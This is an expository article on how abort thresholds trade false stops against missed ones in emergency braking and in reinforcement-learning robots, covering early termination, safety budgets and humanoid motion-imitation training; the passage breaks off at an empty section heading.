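# Abort thresholds in learning robots and autonomous vehicles: what caution costs in exploration, competence and safety

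## What an abort threshold is and what its two errors cost

An abort threshold is the level of estimated danger at which an automatic system breaks off what it is doing and does something safer. Robots that learn by trial and error, fighter aircraft and driverless cars all use them. The threshold may be a probability, a distance, a tilt angle or a number of seconds. Wherever a designer sets it, the system will sometimes stop unnecessarily and sometimes fail to stop before harm occurs. Changing the threshold to make one error rarer generally makes the other more common.

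Automatic emergency braking is a familiar example. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), a notice from the US road-safety regulator, describes it as technology that alerts the driver to an imminent collision and applies the brakes if the driver does not. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h when its camera picks up a dark shape in the lane ahead, which may be a person or the shadow of a tree. Software estimates the danger from the image and compares the estimate with the threshold. If the estimate passes the threshold, the car aborts, meaning it breaks off normal driving because the software rates continuing as too dangerous. The behaviour that takes over, here hard braking, is the fallback. Braking for the shadow is a false abort, since continuing would have been safe. Failing to brake for the person, or braking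 too late, is a missed abort.

A conservative (or strict) threshold aborts at a lower level of danger. The stricter setting can be a lower or a higher number, depending on what the software measures. A car that brakes at a 20% estimated chance of collision is stricter than one that waits for 60%. If the software instead measures the time left before impact, braking at 2.0 seconds is stricter than braking at 1.2 seconds.

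The fallback depends on the machine. A robot arm may return to its start position, and a driverless car that cannot continue its trip is meant to reach a stable stopped state, which engineers call a minimal risk condition. Any fallback can fail or cause damage itself, and both possibilities change where the threshold should be.

### The cost rule

Let continuing cause a harm of size *H* with probability *p*, so that its expected cost is *pH*. Let aborting cost *A*, whether or not the danger was real, and suppose for now that it always prevents the harm. Aborting is then the cheaper choice when *A* is less than *pH*, which is to say when

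*p* > *A*/*H*.

If a needless stop is one-fiftieth as bad as the accident, the car should brake once the chance of an accident passes 2%.

Meteorologists developed the rule for people deciding whether to protect themselves against bad weather. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on a machine-learning weather model, credits it to Thompson in 1952 and Murphy in 1977. In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson (2014) explain that someone whose precaution costs a tenth of the loss it averts should act whenever the forecast probability exceeds 0.1. Doctors use the same reasoning to decide when a suspected disease is probable enough to treat, as *The threshold model revisited* explains. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) applies the rule to sending an answer for review. If the chance of a fault is 30%, review is worthwhile when it costs 20% of the loss it would prevent, but not when it costs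 40%.

Real fallbacks do not always work. If the fallback fails with probability *f*, and the harm then happens as it would have anyway, aborting has an expected cost of *A* + *fpH*. Setting this below *pH* and rearranging gives

*p* > *A*/((1 − *f*)*H*).

If *A* is one-fiftieth of *H*, the threshold is 2% for a perfect fallback, 4% for one that fails half the time and 20% for one that fails nine times in ten. If *A* exceeds (1 − *f*)*H*, the threshold is above 100% and aborting is never worthwhile. The formula is a special case of the one that *Non-probabilistic odds and forecasting with imperfect models* (2015) gives for precautions that reduce a loss without removing it.

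*A* is the term that designers can most easily get wrong, because a stationary machine looks safe and stopping it seems harmless. As *A* approaches zero, so does the threshold, and almost any doubt becomes a reason to stop. If *A* is a millionth of the harm, a chance of slightly more than one in a million justifies a stop, and very few situations on a public road are that safe. If *A* were zero, any chance of harm would justify a stop, and the machine should never move. So *A* has to include every drawback of stopping: lost time, wear, work left undone, and any injury that the stop itself may cause.

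In some problems, a false abort has a cost but a justified one does not. The threshold then changes slightly, to the cost of a false abort divided by the sum of the costs of a false and a missed abort, a formula that *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) attributes to Elkan. The two versions nearly agree when a false abort costs much less than a missed one. For example, a ratio of 5% in the first version becomes about 4.8% in the second.

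The rule takes a probability as its input, but many systems do not produce one. *To do or not to do* (2021) explains that, for classifiers in general, a cost-based threshold needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. A score that only ranks situations from safer to riskier is not enough. An engineer who has only such a score can still try many cut-offs on recorded data, add up the costs of the errors at each, and keep the one with the lowest total, a method that *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* calls thresholding. The costs can also vary from case to case, so the right threshold for braking is lower on an empty road than with a lorry close behind.

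### Rare dangers and false aborts

Most decisions that a working machine makes are safe, so even a trigger with low error rates can produce mostly false aborts. Suppose 10 of 10,000 decisions are dangerous, and a trigger catches 95% of the dangerous ones and fires on 2% of the safe ones. It prevents 9.5 harms on average, but it also causes about 200 false aborts among the 9,990 safe decisions. About 95% of the roughly 209 aborts are therefore false.

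The trigger may still be worth using if each false abort wastes only a few seconds, because it prevents 9.5 accidents in exchange for 200 short delays. The benefit shrinks if some false aborts do as much harm as an accident. If 1% of them do, they add 2 harms to the 0.5 accidents the trigger misses, for a total of 2.5, compared with 10 without the trigger. If 5% do, they add 10 harms, more than the trigger prevents, and the total rises to 10.5. The break-even point is about 4.8%.

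The result depends heavily on how common danger is. If 100 of the 10,000 decisions were dangerous, the same trigger would prevent 95 harms for about 198 false aborts, and nearly a third of its aborts would be justified. A detector tuned on a test track full of staged hazards can therefore look far better there than on ordinary streets.

Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, derives the general condition for warnings that carry a fixed cost. Write *s* for the share of cases that are dangerous, *h* for the share of dangers caught, *F* for the share of safe cases that set off a warning, and *r* for *A*/*H*. Acting on the warnings beats never acting only if

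*h*/*F* > (*r*/(1 − *r*)) × ((1 − *s*)/*s*).

For the trigger above, *h*/*F* is 47.5, and the condition holds as long as *A*/*H* is below about 4.5%. That limit equals the share of the trigger's aborts that are justified, because the probability of danger rises from 0.1% to about 4.5% when the trigger fires, and under the cost rule an abort is worthwhile only if that probability exceeds *A*/*H*.

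Stephenson also argues that someone who fears an unusually bad month more than a slightly worse average should choose a stricter setting and accept more false alarms. In his example, the event occurs one day in 30 and protection costs a tenth of the loss. The average loss is lowest when 8% of safe days bring a warning, but extreme losses are lowest at 23%. The argument is sound for precautions with a fixed price, such as covering crops against frost. It applies less well to a machine whose false aborts occasionally injure someone, because extra aborts can then contribute to a bad month as well as help prevent one.

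US defect investigations give a rough idea of how often needless braking causes crashes. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) covers Daimler's Freightliner and Western Star trucks, and NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) covers two Honda models. For two more popular Hondas, NHTSA listed 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents, and Carrier Management (2024), an insurance trade publication, reported 2,876 complaints. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closed a case about Teslas that slowed without cause under cruise control or the company's more advanced driver assistance, a fault separate from emergency braking.

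| Vehicles | Number on the road | Reports | Reports involving a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daimler trucks, 2017–2022 | 250,000 | 347 | 24 (6.9%) |
| Honda CR-V and Accord | about 3 million | 2,876 | 47 (1.6%) |
| Honda Insight and Passport | 295,125 | 475 | 3 (0.6%) |
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y, 2021–2022 | 695,000 | 25,900 | 0 |

Some of the percentages are above the break-even point in the worked example and some are below it, but they are shares of reports, and nobody has published a count of all false activations. A driver who has crashed is much more likely to complain than one who felt a brief jolt, so the true shares are probably lower. Daimler told the regulator that the vast majority of its trucks' false activations were very short and slowed the trucks by about five miles per hour. The Teslas typically lost 10 to 20 miles per hour over one to three seconds, and their drivers usually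 pressed the accelerator to override the braking. The harm of a false abort evidently depends on how hard the fallback acts and whether anyone can cancel it.

The regulator, NHTSA, is still seeking better data on false-positive braking and the safety risks of unexpected braking. It asked for this data in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, a press release of November 24, 2026 on its proposal to delay a more demanding braking standard.

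### False alarms against delay

A real sensor delivers a stream of noisy readings, so a system doesn't have to make the single yes-or-no decision described so far. It can reduce false aborts by waiting for more readings, but waiting also delays the aborts that are needed, and one that comes too late counts as a missed abort.

Statisticians study this problem under the name of quickest change detection. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with a simulated signal whose average shifts at the 500th sample, by too little to see on a plot. A procedure called CUSUM scores each new sample by how much better it fits "something has changed" than "nothing has changed". It adds the score to a running total, resets the total to zero whenever it would turn negative, and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. With the threshold at 2, the alarm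 came 60 samples after the change, or one second for a sensor that takes 60 readings a second. A threshold of 1 would have detected the change much sooner, but it gave a false alarm at sample 112.

The theory puts a price on the exchange. When false alarms are rare, the best achievable average delay is approximately

|log *α*|/*D*,

where *α* is the rate of false alarms per sample and *D* measures how different the signal looks after the change. Cutting false alarms tenfold therefore adds about 2.3/*D* samples of delay. For a bell-shaped signal that shifts by one standard deviation, *D* is one half and the extra wait is about 5 samples; for a shift half that size it is about 18. A better sensor, which raises *D*, shortens the wait without adding false alarms. Moving the threshold only exchanges one error for the other.

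*Minimum Delay Object Detection From Video* (2019) notes that when nothing limits false alarms, the optimal rule is to declare a detection in the first frame. The same problem arises when a robot can abort without penalty.

The simplest way to wait is to require that a signal persist, for example over three consecutive camera frames, before the system acts on it. If the trigger in the worked example made its errors independently in each frame, the probability of three false firings in a row would be 0.02 cubed, or 8 in a million, and the 200 false aborts would fall to fewer than one. The share of dangers caught would also fall, from 95% to about 86%. No real system does this well, because errors repeat across frames. Many of the Tesla drivers who complained described sunny roads with shadows on them, and a shadow that causes a false detection in one frame is likely to cause another in the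 next.

Waiting also reduces the distance left to stop. At 50 km/h a car covers about 7 metres in half a second, and a fixed half-second timer applies the same delay to a clear detection of a pedestrian as to an ambiguous one. A running total of evidence, as in CUSUM, avoids some of this delay because a few very strong readings can push the total over the threshold almost at once.

### Aborts in training and in deployment

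Several of the machines in later sections learn by reinforcement learning, in which a system improves through trial and error. At each moment the learner is in some state, such as the positions and speeds of a robot's joints, and takes an action, such as turning a motor. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that picks an action for each state. After each action the learner receives a reward, a number the designer has defined to reflect success, such as the distance walked. An episode is one attempt from start to finish. A value function estimates how much reward is still to come from a given state, and a safety critic, which is also learned, estimates how likely an action is to end badly. Exploration means trying actions whose results the learner cannot yet predict well, because some may turn out better than those its policy currently picks.

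An abort during training limits what the learner can experience. If a walking robot's attempt ends whenever its body tilts by ten degrees, the robot cannot practise recovering from a tilt of fifteen. It also collects no evidence on whether fifteen degrees is dangerous, so a threshold that was too strict at the start may never be corrected. On real hardware, a person may have to set the machine up again after each abort. The harm that an abort prevents in training may be small, because a fall in simulation breaks nothing, though a fall in the laboratory can break an expensive leg.

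In deployment, much of the cost of an abort falls on other people. When a truck brakes for an obstacle that is not there, the driver behind has to react, and the regulator opened its Daimler case because of this hazard. A company that counts only its own costs will put *A* too low and set its threshold too strictly. The equivalent mistake in training is to ignore what the learner would have gained by carrying on, which is hard to estimate before anyone has let it continue.

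## Ending a training episode at the first safety violation

In simulation, researchers can stop one learner after a mistake, let another continue, and compare what they learn. The simplest strict rule, called early termination, ends the episode at the first safety violation. It needs no learned estimate of danger, because the violation itself triggers the stop. Engineers were already using early termination as a practical trick when Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, worked out when it leads to the right policy and how much experience it can save.

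### The constrained task and its early-terminated version

The standard model of a task in reinforcement learning is a Markov decision process, in which what happens next depends only on the current state and action. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost for each step and a budget *C*. The learner has to find the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost per episode stays within *C*. In a maze with pools of lava, for example, the reward might come from reaching a target, each step into lava might cost 1, and *C* might be zero.

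Sun and colleagues turn this into a task with no constraint. They keep a running total of the cost and add an absorbing end state, which the learner cannot leave. While the total stays within *C*, the task runs as before. Once it exceeds *C*, the learner moves to the end state and receives a termination reward *r*ₑ, usually a negative number. Any ordinary learning algorithm can then work on the task, because the safety rule is now part of the simulated world.

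The two versions have the same optimal policy if *r*ₑ is low enough. A policy that stays within the budget never triggers termination, so it earns the same total in both. A policy that exceeds the budget earns what it collected before the cut-off, plus *r*ₑ. Suppose the best safe route earns 6 points and an unsafe one collects 9 before the episode ends. If *r*ₑ is −1, the unsafe route earns 8 and is the better choice. The safe route is better only if *r*ₑ is below −3.

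The proof covers deterministic tasks, in which the same action in the same state always has the same result. When outcomes are random, a policy that is safe on average can still have an unlucky episode. The constrained version allows such episodes as long as the expected cost stays within the budget, but early termination penalizes every one. The termination reward then takes the place of the harm in the cost rule, so a lower value means the learner should accept less risk.

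The proof also concerns only the best policy, and a learner starts far from it. In the mazes that Sun and colleagues built, the learner loses 0.1 points per step until it reaches the target, where it earns 30 points per step. A termination reward of zero would satisfy the proof, because no route that ends in lava can beat staying on the target. But a learner that has not yet found the target would lose 3.2 points by surviving all 32 steps of an episode, and less by walking into the lava early. Sun and colleagues set the termination reward to −10, which makes survival the better option from the start.

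### How much experience termination can save

Sun and colleagues call a constraint loose if the best unconstrained policy already satisfies it, and tight if it changes the best policy. A rule against falling is loose for a two-legged robot that has to run as fast as possible, because the robot must stay on its feet anyway. A rule against touching lava is tight when the shortest route to the target crosses lava. If the constraint is loose, termination can only affect how quickly the learner finds the best policy, but if it is tight, termination also determines which policy counts as best.

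The usual measure of learning speed is regret, the total reward a learner misses by not following the best policy from the beginning. If the best safe policy earns 10 points an episode, and a learner earns 2, 5 and 9 in its first three episodes and 10 in every later one, its regret is 8 + 5 + 1 = 14.

Wen and Van Roy (2013), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Deterministic Systems with Value Function Generalization*, analysed learning in deterministic tasks, and Sun and colleagues take a bound from their work. For episodes of *L* steps, the lowest worst-case regret that any algorithm can guarantee is 2*L* times the number of states times the number of actions. Write |*S*| for the number of states and |*Sc*| for the number of forbidden ones. Early termination merges all the forbidden states into a single end state, which leaves |*S*| − |*Sc*| + 1 states to explore. The worst-case regret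 without termination, divided by the worst-case regret with it, is therefore at least

|*S*| / (|*S*| − |*Sc*| + 1).

With 1,000 states, 400 of them forbidden, the ratio is 1,000/601, or about 1.66. It rises to about 9.9 with 900 forbidden states and falls to 1.01 with 10. The bound does not include the steps a learner saves when an episode ends early, so the full saving could be larger.

Besides determinism, the result assumes that the states and actions are few enough to list in a table. It also assumes that a violation consists of entering a forbidden state, and that one entry ends the episode. Finally, it assumes that the learner can't leave the forbidden region, so nothing useful lies beyond it, which excludes a robot that stumbles and could recover.

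Also, the worst-case regret without termination comes from a task in which every policy is safe, while the worst-case regret with termination comes from a task with forbidden states. The figure of 1.66 therefore compares guarantees and doesn't predict the speed-up in any particular maze.

Finally, the bound applies only to algorithms that explore systematically. Wen and Van Roy describe a row of states in which only the far end gives a reward, and the learner has to choose correctly at every step to get there. A learner that tries actions at random needs 2^(*N*−1) episodes on average to find the reward in a row of *N* states, which is more than half a million for 20 states. If the learner instead starts by assuming that every untried action leads to a high reward, its regret grows only in proportion to *N*. The neural networks in Sun and colleagues' experiments have no such guarantee.

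### What the learner no longer sees

Ending episodes early has the drawback of reducing the agent's experience, which Sun and colleagues call limited state visitation. They illustrate it with a simulated agent that moves at random from the centre of a square containing lines of lava. The agent wanders widely when the simulation ignores the lava, but rarely gets far from its starting point when touching lava ends the episode.

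The risk of ending early compounds with every step. If each step has a 5% chance of ending the attempt, only about 19% of attempts last 32 steps, and at 10% only about 3% do. The learner practises the first few moves repeatedly and seldom reaches the later ones, where the reward may be.

Sun and colleagues tried to make the learner generalise better from the little it sees. They started from TD3, a standard algorithm that learns from stored past experience, and added a small recurrent network that summarises the last few states, actions and rewards. When every episode began at the centre of the map, the modified version did much better than TD3 alone. The agent needs to know only its current position to choose a move, so they attribute the gain to generalisation rather than memory.

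They then compared the full method with plain TD3 and two algorithms designed for constrained tasks. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) limits each update so that the predicted cost stays within the budget. PPO-Lagrangian subtracts a weighted cost from the reward and adjusts the weight during training. The table gives successes out of ten, where success meant reaching the target without touching lava.

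| Method | Easy maze | Hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| Early termination with the added network | 10/10 | 8/10 |
| TD3 | 2/10 | 2/10 |
| CPO | 4/10 | 0/10 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 3/10 | 1/10 |

Ten trials is a small sample, but a gap of ten successes to two is unlikely to be luck. It is less clear how much of the gain came from termination, because the winning method also had the extra network and used a different underlying algorithm from CPO and PPO-Lagrangian.

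The locomotion experiments isolate the effect of termination better. Sun and colleagues trained three simulated robots (a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a humanoid) to move forward, with and without a rule that ended the episode when the body dropped too low. TD3 learned to move all three with the rule and none without it, whether or not it had the extra network. Sun and colleagues explain that termination greatly reduces the number of states the learner must handle. Without it, a fallen robot can spend the rest of an episode collecting experience that is useless for running.

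These tasks normally give the robot a small bonus for every step it stays up. Sun and colleagues removed the bonus during training to compare the rewards fairly, which may have exaggerated the difference. Without the bonus or termination, a robot that fell lost only the distance it would have covered.

Ending episodes at the threshold removed experience that the learner didn't need in locomotion. In the maze, it also cut off attempts that might have found the target. The same rule can therefore speed up learning on one task and slow it down on another, depending on what the learner would have experienced after crossing the threshold.

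### Tightening a budget to zero

Some tasks allow a limited amount of unsafe behaviour, measured as a cost. Sun and colleagues took three such tasks, set their cost budgets to zero and ended each episode at the first cost. In the first task, a simulated point collects rewards among hazards, and the original budget was 25 per episode. The second replaces the point with a car, which is harder to steer, and its original budget was 50. In the third, a point gathers apples and avoids bombs, and the original budget of 0.1 allowed one bomb every ten games on average.

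The stricter rule did not reduce the final reward. In all three tasks, the method had the best combination of high reward and low cost among the algorithms tested. For the car, Sun and colleagues also trained a version that kept the original budget and received the remaining budget and time as extra inputs. The zero-budget version ended with a lower cost and a higher reward, probably because a car driven carefully can collect the rewards without touching a hazard, so the budget helped little and tracking it made the task harder to learn.

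An example in their appendix has the opposite outcome. An agent starts enclosed by a rectangle of forbidden ground and must get outside to do well. A budget of 1 lets it cross once. If the budget is zero, any crossing ends the episode, so the agent never learns how to behave outside, however long it trains. It can still have a perfect safety record by staying inside, which could easily be mistaken for success. Tightening the budget to zero keeps the task solvable only if some good policy commits no violations, and a designer may not know in advance whether one exists.

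### The penalty hidden in an early end

According to the proof, any sufficiently low termination reward works equally well. In practice, Sun and colleagues found that lower values made the learner more conservative, which reduced both its safety cost and its reward. They chose −10 in the mazes and −1 elsewhere. The termination reward therefore affects strictness separately from the threshold, and a designer can make a learner too conservative with either.

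*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) reports the same problem in another setting. Penalties for failures early in training produced policies that avoided the water in a simulated world but never completed the task.

An early end can have this effect even without an explicit penalty. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) describes a robot policy that improves through practice while an expert watches and can press an emergency stop. When the researchers recorded each stop as a true ending, the policy learned to avoid stops above all else and its success rate collapsed, even with the new reward set to zero throughout. An ending removes all the reward that would have followed. If a policy is expected to earn 40 more points, a stop loses it those 40 points, whether or not there is also a penalty.

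The researchers fixed this by treating the stop as a truncation. The episode still ends with the same physical abort, but the learner's value function estimates the rewards that would have followed and counts them as if the attempt had continued. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead keeps the simulation running and reduces the weight of future rewards after each violation.

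### The price of a strict threshold in theory

Theorists have also worked out how a stricter threshold affects performance when the episode continues after a violation. Zuo and He (2025), in *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, consider a learner that does not know the safety threshold and has to estimate it from noisy samples. A pessimistic learner uses the strict end of the plausible range, and an optimistic one uses the lenient end. For both, regret and total violation grow no faster than the square root of the number of episodes, apart from logarithmic factors. Zuo and He conclude that pessimistic thresholds give fewer violations but more regret than optimistic ones.

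The pessimistic setting multiplies one term of the regret bound by about √(states × actions), which is 10 for a task with 20 states and 5 actions. Both bounds are upper limits on regret, so the strict learner has a weaker guarantee on reward but will not necessarily collect less reward on a given task. The theorems apply only to tasks small enough to list in a table, and they require at least one policy that satisfies the limit with some margin.

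That room, the slack *g*, is the distance between the limit and the cost of the safest possible policy. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, study a learner that aims to stay inside the limit by a safety margin. In each episode of *L* steps, a margin of size *m* lowers the bound on the violation by *m* and raises the bound on lost reward by up to (*L*/*g*) × *m*. With 100 steps and a slack of 10, each unit of margin raises the bound on lost reward by up to 10 units. With a slack of 1, it raises that bound by up to 100.

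The FlexDOME algorithm starts with a large safety margin and reduces it as the learner gathers data. The total violation stays nearly constant however long training lasts, even though safe episodes cannot cancel unsafe ones. But its regret grows faster, as *T*^(5/6) over *T* episodes, compared with √*T* for the best algorithms without this guarantee. Ignoring constants, the regret after a million episodes is 100,000 rather than 1,000.

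Because of its constants, FlexDOME's proof allows violations in every episode of a long initial period and prescribes a margin far larger than the task needs. In their experiments, Zuo and colleagues multiplied the margin by 0.00001 because the theory was too conservative. FlexDOME still kept violations close to zero, with slightly more regret than a leading rival when the limit was fixed, but the proof does not cover this smaller margin.

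*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) shows that if the final policy may exceed the limit by a small amount, learning takes about as many training episodes as it would with no constraint. If the final policy must not exceed the limit, the number of episodes rises by a factor of about (*L*/*g*)². For the task with *L* = 100 steps, that factor is 100 if the slack *g* is 10, and 10,000 if it is 1. No algorithm can avoid this growth, because *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022) proves a matching lower bound, which holds even for a learner that can try any action in any state.

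Strictness therefore has a small downside when there are many safe policies and a very large one when there are hardly any. However, the guarantee of Liu and colleagues covers only the final policy, and their learner can violate the limit during training.

### Taking risks early or not at all

Wei, Liu and Ying (2023) argue in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* that caution at the start can make a learner less safe later. Their learner has to respect a limit at every step but starts without knowing which actions are safe. It can only find out by trying some that look dangerous, and what it learns early makes all later episodes safer. Their algorithm uses optimistic estimates of both reward and cost for untested actions. It also penalises actions that still look unsafe, with a weight that rises at least as fast as the episode number, so it becomes stricter over time.

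Wei and colleagues add up every excess over the safety limit without letting episodes under the limit offset it. If half of 100 episodes went one unit over and the other half stayed one unit under, an ordinary sum would be zero, but theirs would be 50. By this measure, the total violation grows roughly as the square root of the number of episodes, so the average per episode falls tenfold between episode 100 and episode 10,000. They also prove that no algorithm can make the total grow more slowly in every such task. Both results depend on a linear model of how the world responds to actions. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) likewise permits violations during exploration and limits their total size.

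Wei and colleagues tested the algorithm for 1,000 episodes on a 10-by-10 grid with hazards, where the agent moved in its chosen direction 90% of the time. It earned about as much reward as a learner that ignored safety, with far fewer safety violations. It also outperformed a common method that lets safe steps offset unsafe ones. But the experiment did not include a cautious learner that starts from known safe actions, so it does not show whether aggressive exploration beats conservative exploration. The argument also assumes that the learner survives its early mistakes, which is reasonable in a simulator, but a robot that breaks on its tenth attempt gets no benefit from later, safer attempts.

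If violations are unacceptable even in training, training has to start from some prior knowledge. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) start with a rough model of the machine with a known maximum error, and at least one policy that is safe under every version of the machine consistent with that model. Their algorithm samples many of these versions and runs only policies that keep the expected cost within the limit, with a margin, under all the sampled versions. Each policy must also pass through situations that the model can't yet predict well. The new data narrow the range of possible versions, so more policies qualify as safe. Training ends when no safe policy would provide enough new information.

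With high probability, every policy the algorithm runs then satisfies the limit. The limit applies to the expected cost, so a single run can still exceed it. The proof assumes that the random noise is of a particular kind and that the machine behaves smoothly. The final policy is close to the best one the learner can reach through a continuous series of safe policies. If a better policy lies beyond a gap of unsafe ones, the algorithm may never find it, much like the agent inside the forbidden rectangle.

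In simulated tests with a pendulum and with a pole balanced on a cart, the algorithm kept to the limit throughout training in five runs and came close to the best possible reward. A version that relied on a single average model broke the limit in both tasks.

Vignola and colleagues also trained a remote-controlled race car to drive around a stack of tyres, starting from recorded driving data. Over three runs, the car improved on its starting policy and stayed within the cost limit, while a version that used only an average estimate of the cost had more costly collisions. The car used neural networks in place of the models in the proof, so the formal guarantee does not cover it. The method also works in separate episodes, so in practice someone has to put the car back at the start after each one.

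## How far a humanoid robot may stray before its practice attempt is stopped

In simulation, a computer can return a robot to the start of an attempt instantly, using almost no resources. Researchers use these resets to teach humanoid robots to jump, dance and kick by copying recorded human movements. The learner fails thousands of times before it succeeds, and an abort threshold determines how long each failed attempt continues. Letting a failed attempt run on wastes only computing time, but the learner loses practice if the threshold stops an attempt that should have continued. Stopping a simulated robot does no harm, unlike cutting the power to a real one while it is balancing.

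### Copying a reference motion

In *ASAP*, Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained the Unitree G1, a humanoid 1.35 m tall, to copy movements such as Cristiano Ronaldo's jumping half-turn. They filmed people, reconstructed the movements in three dimensions and fitted them to the robot's body to produce reference motions, which specify where each part of the robot should be at every moment. The policy receives the robot's recent joint angles, speeds and tilt, plus a number that runs from 0 at the start of the motion to 1 at the end. It outputs target angles for 23 joints and earns reward for keeping the body close to the reference.

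Ending an attempt when the robot strays too far keeps it from collecting useless experience after a fall, as in Sun and colleagues' locomotion tasks. It can also serve as a punishment. Gao and colleagues subtract 200 points when an attempt is ended this way, while the weights of the rewards for good tracking add up to 7.45 per step. If each reward is worth at most its weight, the penalty cancels out about 27 steps of perfect tracking, and the robot also loses everything it would have earned afterwards.

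Gao and colleagues report that under such a rule, a policy learning to jump often failed early in training and learned to stay on the ground, which avoids the penalties for a bad landing. They responded with a termination curriculum, which changes the threshold during training. At first an attempt ends only when the robot is 1.5 m from the reference, and the tolerance then shrinks gradually to 0.3 m. The robot is meant to learn balance before precision.

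Suppose the reference motion leaps one metre forward. A robot that stands still ends up one metre behind, which is within the early tolerance of 1.5 m, so its attempt continues and it can practise staying upright. With a tolerance of 0.3 m, the same attempt ends partway through the leap. The loose early tolerance permits standing still, which Gao and colleagues wanted to avoid, but tightening the tolerance later makes that behaviour unrewarding.

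They also start each attempt at a random point in the motion, with the robot already in the matching pose and moving at the matching speed. When every attempt started at the beginning of the motion, the policy had to master the take-off before it could practise the landing, and training failed. Random starts widen the range of states the policy visits, because it can reach the end of a motion without first getting through the beginning.

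Gao and colleagues call the curriculum crucial for stable training, but in their main experiments they compared ways of correcting the simulator's physics and did not vary the threshold. The trained robots' success shows that the full training method works, but not how much the curriculum contributed. Li, Chi and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Locomotion*, adopted the curriculum for a robot that follows written instructions, with the same starting tolerance and a similar explanation. They tested several other parts of their method but asserted the curriculum's benefit without testing it.

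### Does a loose start help?

Lei, Cao and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *KungfuAthleteBot*. They trained a G1 in three stages on movements reconstructed from videos of martial artists. The largest permitted error in a joint angle is 90 degrees in the first stage, 22.5 in the second and 30 in the third. The height limit for the robot's main body tightens from 0.5 m to 0.3 m, then returns to 0.5 m. They relax the limits in the last stage because it adds harder pushes and random changes in mass, gravity and friction, and a strict limit would end attempts that the robot could still save.

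Lei and colleagues compared this schedule with training under the second-stage limits from the start, using a sideways flip with a full turn. Training under the strict limits stalled at a reward of 7.8, while the three-stage schedule reached 54.6. They explain that strict limits early in training ended attempts too soon, so the policy explored too little.

The gap is large, but the comparison covers a single motion, and the rewards also change between the stages. An attempt that ends early has less time to collect reward, so the figures partly measure how long the attempts lasted. The strict limit was also unusually hard to meet here, because motions reconstructed from video can contain movements that no robot could perform, such as floating during a jump. A strict threshold then stops the robot for failing to copy an error in the reference.

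A robot with better reference motions may not need the schedule. *BeyondMimic* (Liao, Truong and colleagues, 2025) used fixed limits to train a robot to perform the same Ronaldo celebration as Gao and colleagues' robot, along with cartwheels and spinning jumps. An attempt ends when the main body's height or tilt is too far from the reference, or when a hand or foot is at the wrong height. Horizontal drift does not end an attempt, so a robot that lands a little short can carry on. Choosing which errors end an attempt may therefore reduce the need to loosen the threshold, though nobody has compared the two approaches under otherwise equal conditions.

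### A chance of stopping that grows with the violation

A fixed cut-off treats a tiny violation and a huge one alike. In *CaT* (Constraints as Terminations), Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) made the probability of termination depend on how far the robot exceeds a limit. They gave Solo-12, a light four-legged robot, more than 60 limits on quantities such as joint torque (twisting force), joint speed and the force of each footstep.

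The probability of termination at each step is

*δ* = the largest value, over all limits *i*, of *pᵢ* × min(*cᵢ*/*mᵢ*, 1).

Here *cᵢ* is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit *i*, or zero if it stays within the limit. The value *mᵢ* is a running average of the largest violations in recent training data, and *pᵢ* is the highest termination probability the designer allows for that limit.

Solo-12's joints should not apply more than 3 newton-metres of torque. Suppose one applies 3.6, the recent largest violations average 2 newton-metres above the limit, *p* is 0.25, and the robot respects every other limit. Then

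*δ* = 0.25 × 0.6/2 = 0.075.

The simulation continues, but the learning algorithm multiplies the reward at that step and all later rewards by 1 − *δ*, here 0.925. Ten such steps in a row reduce later rewards to about 46% of their value. Halving the excess torque would halve *δ*, so the learner benefits from a partial improvement, whereas under a fixed cut-off it would gain nothing until it met the limit.

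For most limits, *p* rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training, which is another way to start loosely and become stricter. For collisions of the body or knees and for hard footsteps, *p* is 1 throughout.

Chane-Sane and colleagues compared this method with stricter ones on flat ground in simulation, with four training runs each. With this method, the robot earned an average reward of 682.9 and exceeded a torque limit 0.5% of the time. It earned no reward when they set *p* to 1 for every limit. It also earned none under a rule, modelled on Sun and colleagues' early termination, that ended all future reward at any violation.

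They suggest that an untrained robot always violates some limit, so it never receives any useful feedback. This is plausible, because a robot that respected each of 60 limits 95% of the time, independently of the others, would respect all of them in only about 5% of steps. Sun and colleagues' walking robots had only one rule, against falling. A strict threshold that works for one condition can therefore fail when a designer applies it to dozens at once. The experiment does not isolate the effect of raising *p* gradually, because no version kept *p* at a constant intermediate value.

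Further tests on the real robot show that unnecessary limits can make it fail more often. Chane-Sane and colleagues normally apply rules about walking style, such as keeping the body level, only on flat ground, but they also trained a version that had to follow these rules everywhere. Each version made 160 attempts at stairs, a slope and a platform. The normal version succeeded in 79.4% of them and the stricter one in 34.4%, since a robot has to tilt its body to climb. The stricter version also exceeded its torque limits 3.7% of the time, compared with 0.5% for the normal one.

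### Time to get up after a fall

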